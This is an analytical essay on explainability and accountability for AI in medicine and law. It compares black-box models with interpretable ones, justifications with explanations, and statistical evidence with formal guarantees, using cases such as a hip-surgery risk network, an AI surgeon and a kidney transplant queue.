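| Position | From the consultant | From the hospital, about the network |
|---|---|---|
| Zerilli and colleagues | Her main reasons, and review of her work | The main factors, what would have changed the result, and the same level of review |
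| Doshi-Velez and colleagues | Reasons where the law requires them | An explanation in the same situations, and stored records that make it possible |
| Hill | Her main reasons | More transparency than from her, unless its hidden processes prove as stable and safe as hers |
| Design explanations | Her main reasons | Also how it works, where this is feasible at a reasonable cost |
| Mindshaping | Reasons that she will stand by in later cases | A warning that its stated reasons do not commit it to anything |
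| Mental privacy | Her reasons, but not her private thoughts | No limit for the network's own sake, only for other people's |

Much of the disagreement in the last column disappears once we specify who would receive the information. The patient can use the main factors behind the advice and the change that would have altered it, and nobody in the table objects to giving her those. The further demands mostly serve experts who could find a wrong rule before it affected her advice. A hospital could meet nearly all the demands in the table by explaining the network to the patient about as fully as the consultant explains herself, and examining the network far more closely than it examines the consultant.

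Some lawyers would instead let the standard depend on the task. Park (2023), in *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation*, proposes fairness and explainability for systems that allocate, accuracy and explainability for those that punish, and accuracy, robustness and privacy for those he calls cognitive. The hip network might count as cognitive if it only estimates a risk, but as allocative if it also decides who gets a scarce place on the surgical list. The British citizens' juries would have agreed with Park about criminal justice. But they did not demand explanations for allocation in general, since nearly all of them put accuracy first for matching kidneys to patients.

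So far, the case has treated the consultant and the network as separate advisers, but they will seldom be separate. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) argues that what matters in the end is whether people can explain the decision, and that an opaque system may support even a high-risk decision if it has the right role. It warns against uses that leave people only checking a machine's outputs. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, takes a similar view of science. He agrees that science depends on trust between people, but denies that using an opaque system prevents scientists from taking responsibility for its results.

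On this view, the patient needs an explanation from the consultant, who may consult the network as she would a colleague. But suppose the consultant was inclined to operate until she saw the 9%, and then explained her decision not to by citing the patient's weak heart. That would be a good reason, but it would leave out what changed her mind. She might not notice the omission, since people are often wrong about what influenced them. The hospital could guard against this by having her write down her own view before she sees the network's figure. If the two differ and she then changes her advice, the patient should hear that the network was part of the reason.

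## Accountability without explanation

If the hip patient's consultant relies on the network's 9%, she is using a tool without knowing how it works. Doctors do the same when they prescribe paracetamol, because scientists still don't fully understand how it relieves pain. Babic and colleagues argue that people trust medicines because of the trials and institutions behind them, not because they know the mechanism. FDA approval would reassure nobody if the public thought the agency did not care about patients' safety. By the same reasoning, a hospital could account for a network by showing that it works and that somebody trustworthy has checked it.

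Medical history gives this argument some support. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and nobody is certain why lithium stabilises mood. Treatments based on plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing as much of the breast as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until trials showed they were wrong. Many expected large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to prevent disease. Researchers tested this in people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped the trial early because those taking the supplements were getting lung cancer and dying more often than the control group.

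Some philosophers conclude that in medicine a tested result is often more reliable than the theory that explains it. Engineers can explain why a bridge will hold because they know nearly all the relevant causes, but doctors rarely know so much. On this view, some patients will die unnecessarily if a hospital chooses a model people can understand over a more accurate black box.

In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) respond to the charge that choosing interpretable systems over more accurate black boxes is a "lethal prejudice". They argue that clinicians may prefer the interpretable systems. Suppose doctors are right 80% of the time on their own and a black box is right 90% of the time, but they follow it for only half their patients. They will be right about 85% of the time. They would do better with an interpretable model that was right 88% of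 the time and that they always followed. A hospital should therefore measure what happens when doctors use a model, not just the model's own accuracy. But this argument gives no reason to prefer the interpretable model if doctors would follow the black box anyway.

The comparison with drugs also has a weakness. A tablet contains the same substance everywhere, whereas a network's output depends on how each hospital records patient data. Good results in one hospital are therefore weaker evidence that a network will work in the next than they would be for a drug.

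### A surgeon with a better average

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argued for black boxes on Twitter on 20 February 2020. He asked people to imagine having cancer and choosing between an AI surgeon that cures 90% of patients but cannot explain how it works and a human surgeon who cures 80%, and asked whether they would want the AI surgeon to be illegal. He also points out, in the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, that people cannot explain how they recognise a written number either.

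If the two rates held for every kind of patient, a ban would cost ten cures in every 100 operations. The AI researcher Kate Crawford replied by asking who was in the 10%. The AI surgeon might have learned mostly from white men and do worse for women and Black people. *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* adds that the best choice depends on whether the two surgeons fail with the same patients. The following invented figures for 1,000 patients match Hinton's rates:

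| Patients cured | Typical tumours (800 patients) | Unusual tumours (200 patients) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI surgeon | 780 | 120 | 900 |
| Human surgeon | 640 | 160 | 800 |
| AI for typical tumours, human for unusual ones | 780 | 160 | 940 |

A patient with an unusual tumour might have a 60% chance of a cure from the AI surgeon and an 80% chance from the human one, in which case Hinton's averages would lead her to the wrong choice. *Una dicotomía engañosa y una paradoja ética* likewise says that the choice depends on how complex the cancer is and how typical the patient is. The cure rate for human surgeons is also an average over many surgical teams. Some teams might cure more than 90% of their patients, and others might have improved their results by taking easier cases.

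Crawford's objection calls for more detailed statistics rather than an explanation. A hospital can send patients with unusual tumours to the human surgeon without knowing how either surgeon works. But someone first has to think of comparing results for usual and unusual tumours, and an explanation of the AI surgeon's decisions might suggest which comparison to make.

### What the results must cover

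Hinton's question supplies the cure rates, which a hospital would have to find out. Tests on past records are not enough, because the pneumonia model passed such tests while treating asthma as protective. Better evidence would come from a trial that randomly assigned patients to treatment with or without the model. Its precision depends on the number of patients. If each group has $n$ patients and the observed cure rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the standard error of the difference between them is

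$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

With 100 patients in each group and cure rates of 90% for the AI surgeon and 80% for the comparison group, the standard error of the difference is 5 percentage points. The AI surgeon's advantage could plausibly be anything from about 0 to 20 points. If 20 patients in each group had unusual tumours, and the cure rates for them were 60% with the AI surgeon and 80% in the comparison group, the standard error would be about 14 points. The AI surgeon could plausibly be anywhere from 48 points worse to 8 points better for these patients, so the trial would not have established that it was worse for them.

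Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest that if a system makes fewer mistakes without explanations, people might only need to monitor it to check that its mistakes do not fall on protected groups. As the calculation shows, this check can require far more patients than a trial includes, so a hospital would have to keep counting mistakes after it started using the model. Monitoring could also reveal that the model had become less accurate because the hospital had bought new scanners or begun to treat different patients.

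Evidence of whether a model works sometimes arrives too late to help the first patients. Babic and colleagues discuss a model for predicting when patients will die, loosely based on a Stanford network that predicts deaths 3 to 12 months ahead. A hospital might have to wait a year to learn whether this month's predictions were right. Even then, the results could be misleading, because if a prediction leads doctors to stop aggressive treatment and the patient dies sooner as a result, the prediction will look accurate partly because of its own effect.

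### Justifying a decision instead of explaining it

Even a perfect record would not settle every question about the mortality model, such as whether a hospital should tell patients when they are likely to die, since the news could disrupt the rest of their lives. Explaining the model's calculation would not help to answer this. Babic and colleagues argue that the hospital needs a justification, meaning normative reasons for accepting the model's expected benefits and harms. They think people can trust a reliable model with such a justification even if nobody can explain how it works.

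They also argue that understanding a model is not enough for trust. A simple, open formula for allocating donated organs could weigh all the right factors but also lower a patient's chances if she drives a red sports car. Everyone could understand this formula, and they would trust it less because they understood it.

Babic and colleagues' main example is a queue for kidneys. White patients aged 51 to 60 and in poor health hold the first 50 places, and Black patients aged 21 to 30 and in good health hold the next 50. Tom, one of the Black patients, is 57th. To justify his place, the hospital could consider how much he needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed and how many good years it would give him compared with others. It might also hold that race must never count, whatever the consequences. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify Tom's place.

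They consider one possible defence, that the hospital drew the order at random. They don't decide whether a fair process can justify an unequal result, and suspect that it depends on the case. Chance might be a fair way to distribute scarce vaccines in an emergency but a wrong way to allocate kidneys in ordinary times. In Tom's case, a random draw would put all 50 white patients first only about once in $10^{29}$ tries, so nobody should believe this defence without evidence of how the draw worked. When a hospital justifies a result by the process behind it, people need to know that the hospital followed that process, and if the process is a network, finding this out comes close to explaining the network.

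A justification can also fail because the model predicts the wrong thing. Researchers reported in 2019 that an algorithm for allocating care used predicted medical spending as a substitute for medical need. It predicted spending accurately, but Black patients were much sicker than white patients with the same predicted spending. If care should go to those who need it most, predicting spending more accurately would not have made the allocation fairer.

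Babic and colleagues compare their view to how American appeal courts work. An appeal judge usually accepts the trial court's findings of fact and looks for legal errors. She assesses the reasons in the trial judge's opinion and does not try to discover what motivated him. She may suspect that he favours the police because he used to be a prosecutor, but this makes no legal difference if his stated reasons are sound.

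Evidence that the judge had taken a bribe would matter, but Babic and colleagues treat such a case as an extreme exception. The comparable problem may be common in models, because a network can easily pick up a patient's race from other data without anyone intending it. A hospital therefore has reason to check routinely for influences that an appeal court would rarely look into.

### Fairness and the chance to object

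Babic and colleagues want people, not software, to write justifications, because facts about what most people prefer cannot establish what is right. Other supporters of justifiability imagine a second program that writes an argument for each recommendation a black box makes. The argument would not have to match the black box's calculation. A doctor or banker would read it and accept the recommendation only if the argument was sound.

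They defend this idea with the case of Dave, who has late-stage cancer. Chemotherapy might give him a few more years, but it would probably cause mouth ulcers and take away his appetite. He comes from a community where food is central, and sees little point in living if he cannot enjoy it. The black box recommends palliative care, partly because of his ethnic group. An explanation would show Dave only that his ethnicity had counted, while a justification would show him that chemotherapy could spoil his enjoyment of food, a consideration his doctor had overlooked. He could then object if food mattered less to him than the extra years.

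The example is persuasive because Dave fits the pattern for his group. Another patient from the same community might care little about food and still get the same recommendation. Learning that his ethnicity had affected the recommendation would warn him that it was based on a guess about what he wanted.

A justification can also hide discrimination. Suppose a bank refuses a loan to Sam, who is Black and has a credit score of 680, because his score is below 720. It refuses similar white applicants only if they score below 660. Either threshold would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, so the reason it gives Sam looks acceptable. Supporters of justifiability reply that an explanation of Sam's refusal might not expose the bias either, and that auditors could find it by checking whether the bank's reasons were consistent. They are right that one explanation may not be enough, but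 the auditors would also need the bank's reasons for approving loans, because the bank would not have refused a white applicant with a score of 680.

### Convincing reasons for bad decisions

A program that can argue for any recommendation will also argue for the wrong ones. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, compare it to a rhetorician whom a doctor hires to defend all her decisions. He can make almost anything sound convincing, so his arguments give patients no reason to trust her. Making the program better at arguing could make this problem worse. (Savulescu is also one of Babic's co-authors.)

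Supporters of such programs reply that an argument for a wrong decision must contain a false statement or a bad inference, which an expert might catch. They add that people are better at finding mistakes in others' arguments than in their own. Both points are plausible. But the clinicians in Jabbour's trial did no better when explanations highlighted a model's faults, and a fluent argument could hide them.

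Having people write the justifications would not remove the danger, because a hospital's managers can rationalise too. Babic and colleagues acknowledge that some people may use justifications merely to placate those who lose out. They still see value in making an institution commit to a reason, because others can then challenge that reason. If a hospital says during a flu outbreak that it treated the sickest patients first, people can ask why it refused Black patients four times as often as white ones. The white patients may have been sicker, or the hospital's test may have missed illness in Black patients.

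### What doctors learn from a model's reasons

Lim and colleagues think that doctors who cannot see how a model reached its recommendation lose the ability to engage with it critically. Critical engagement means treating the model somewhat like a colleague, by assessing its reasons and deciding whether to change one's mind. In one example, a doctor favours one treatment and the model recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She investigates, finds that people in his ethnic group are more prone to a disease she had overlooked, and changes her decision.

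With a black box, she would have had to either overrule a model that is usually right or act against her own judgement without knowing what was wrong with it. Lim and colleagues regard the second option as a threat to her integrity. She would also find it hard to account for her decision, since citing the model's recommendation would not explain why the treatment was better.

They support their view with a study of cardiac arrest patients, in which a model associated creatinine with how well they did. This led researchers to develop a new score, which included creatinine, for deciding who should receive a form of life support. The study is evidence that researchers can learn from a model, but doctors on a busy ward may have less opportunity to do so.

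Lim and colleagues concede that a justification unrelated to the model's calculation could also prompt a doctor to think. They reply that the way an accurate model reaches its answers has a record of success, while an argument written afterwards has none. But a doctor may not be able to interpret the model's calculation. Lim and colleagues discuss a model that recommends palliative care partly because a patient plays badminton. His doctor might take badminton as a sign of an active life and ask him about it, which could start a useful conversation. However, the connection would be her own guess, and the model might have relied on a coincidence in its training data.

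They do not claim that transparency is always necessary or that it outweighs accuracy. In an emergency, the time a doctor spends examining reasons can be dangerous. They cite a study of children with cardiac arrest, in which each extra minute before the ambulance arrived lowered the odds of surviving to leave hospital by 12%.

### Whether legal reasons need a motive

Some legal scholars reject black boxes for decisions by public authorities because software has no motives. Sarid and Ben-Zvi, for example, argue that administrative law is concerned with the reasons an official actually considered. Slosser and Olsen (2025), in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, reply that the law requires the institution to justify its decision, not the official to describe her thoughts. If someone asks her to elaborate, she has to reconstruct the institution's reasons, whatever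 her own were. They conclude that software's lack of motives doesn't matter if it can give legal reasons as good as a person's.

This may be true when an authority has to show that it interpreted a statute correctly, but it is not true of all law. Most American discrimination cases depend on intent. Babic and colleagues say that people refused loans need a justification more than an explanation. But Sam's bank would break the American rule on refusal letters if it sent him a sensible argument that had played no part in its decision.

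### Matching the tool to the problem

Doshi-Velez and colleagues compare explanation with two other ways of holding a system to account: statistical evidence about its results, and formal guarantees, which are mathematical proofs that the system has a certain property or follows a certain procedure.

| Tool | Where it works well | Example | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal guarantee | Problems that people can define completely | Proving that an encryption system is secure | Few real problems are so well defined |
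| Statistical evidence | Outcomes that people can define and measure, if they can wait for some to go wrong | Comparing an automatic landing system's safety record with that of human pilots | Cannot establish blame for a particular decision |
| Explanation | Goals that nobody can define fully, or inputs that may be wrong | Showing a refused borrower that the lender relied on a false entry in her record | Takes engineering work and may reduce accuracy |

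Statistics are especially suitable under strict liability, where reasons do not matter. They may also be the only evidence of a bias that no single decision reveals. But if an aircraft crashes while using a landing system with an excellent record, investigators cannot determine from that record whether the system or something else was to blame.

A hospital might need all three tools for the transplant queue Tom is in. A proof could establish that the software ranks patients by the published rule, and statistics could show how long patients live after their transplants. Tom would still need an explanation to discover that someone had entered the wrong age for him. Even if the hospital had his correct age and followed the rule exactly, he could object that the rule was unfair, and someone would have to defend it to him.
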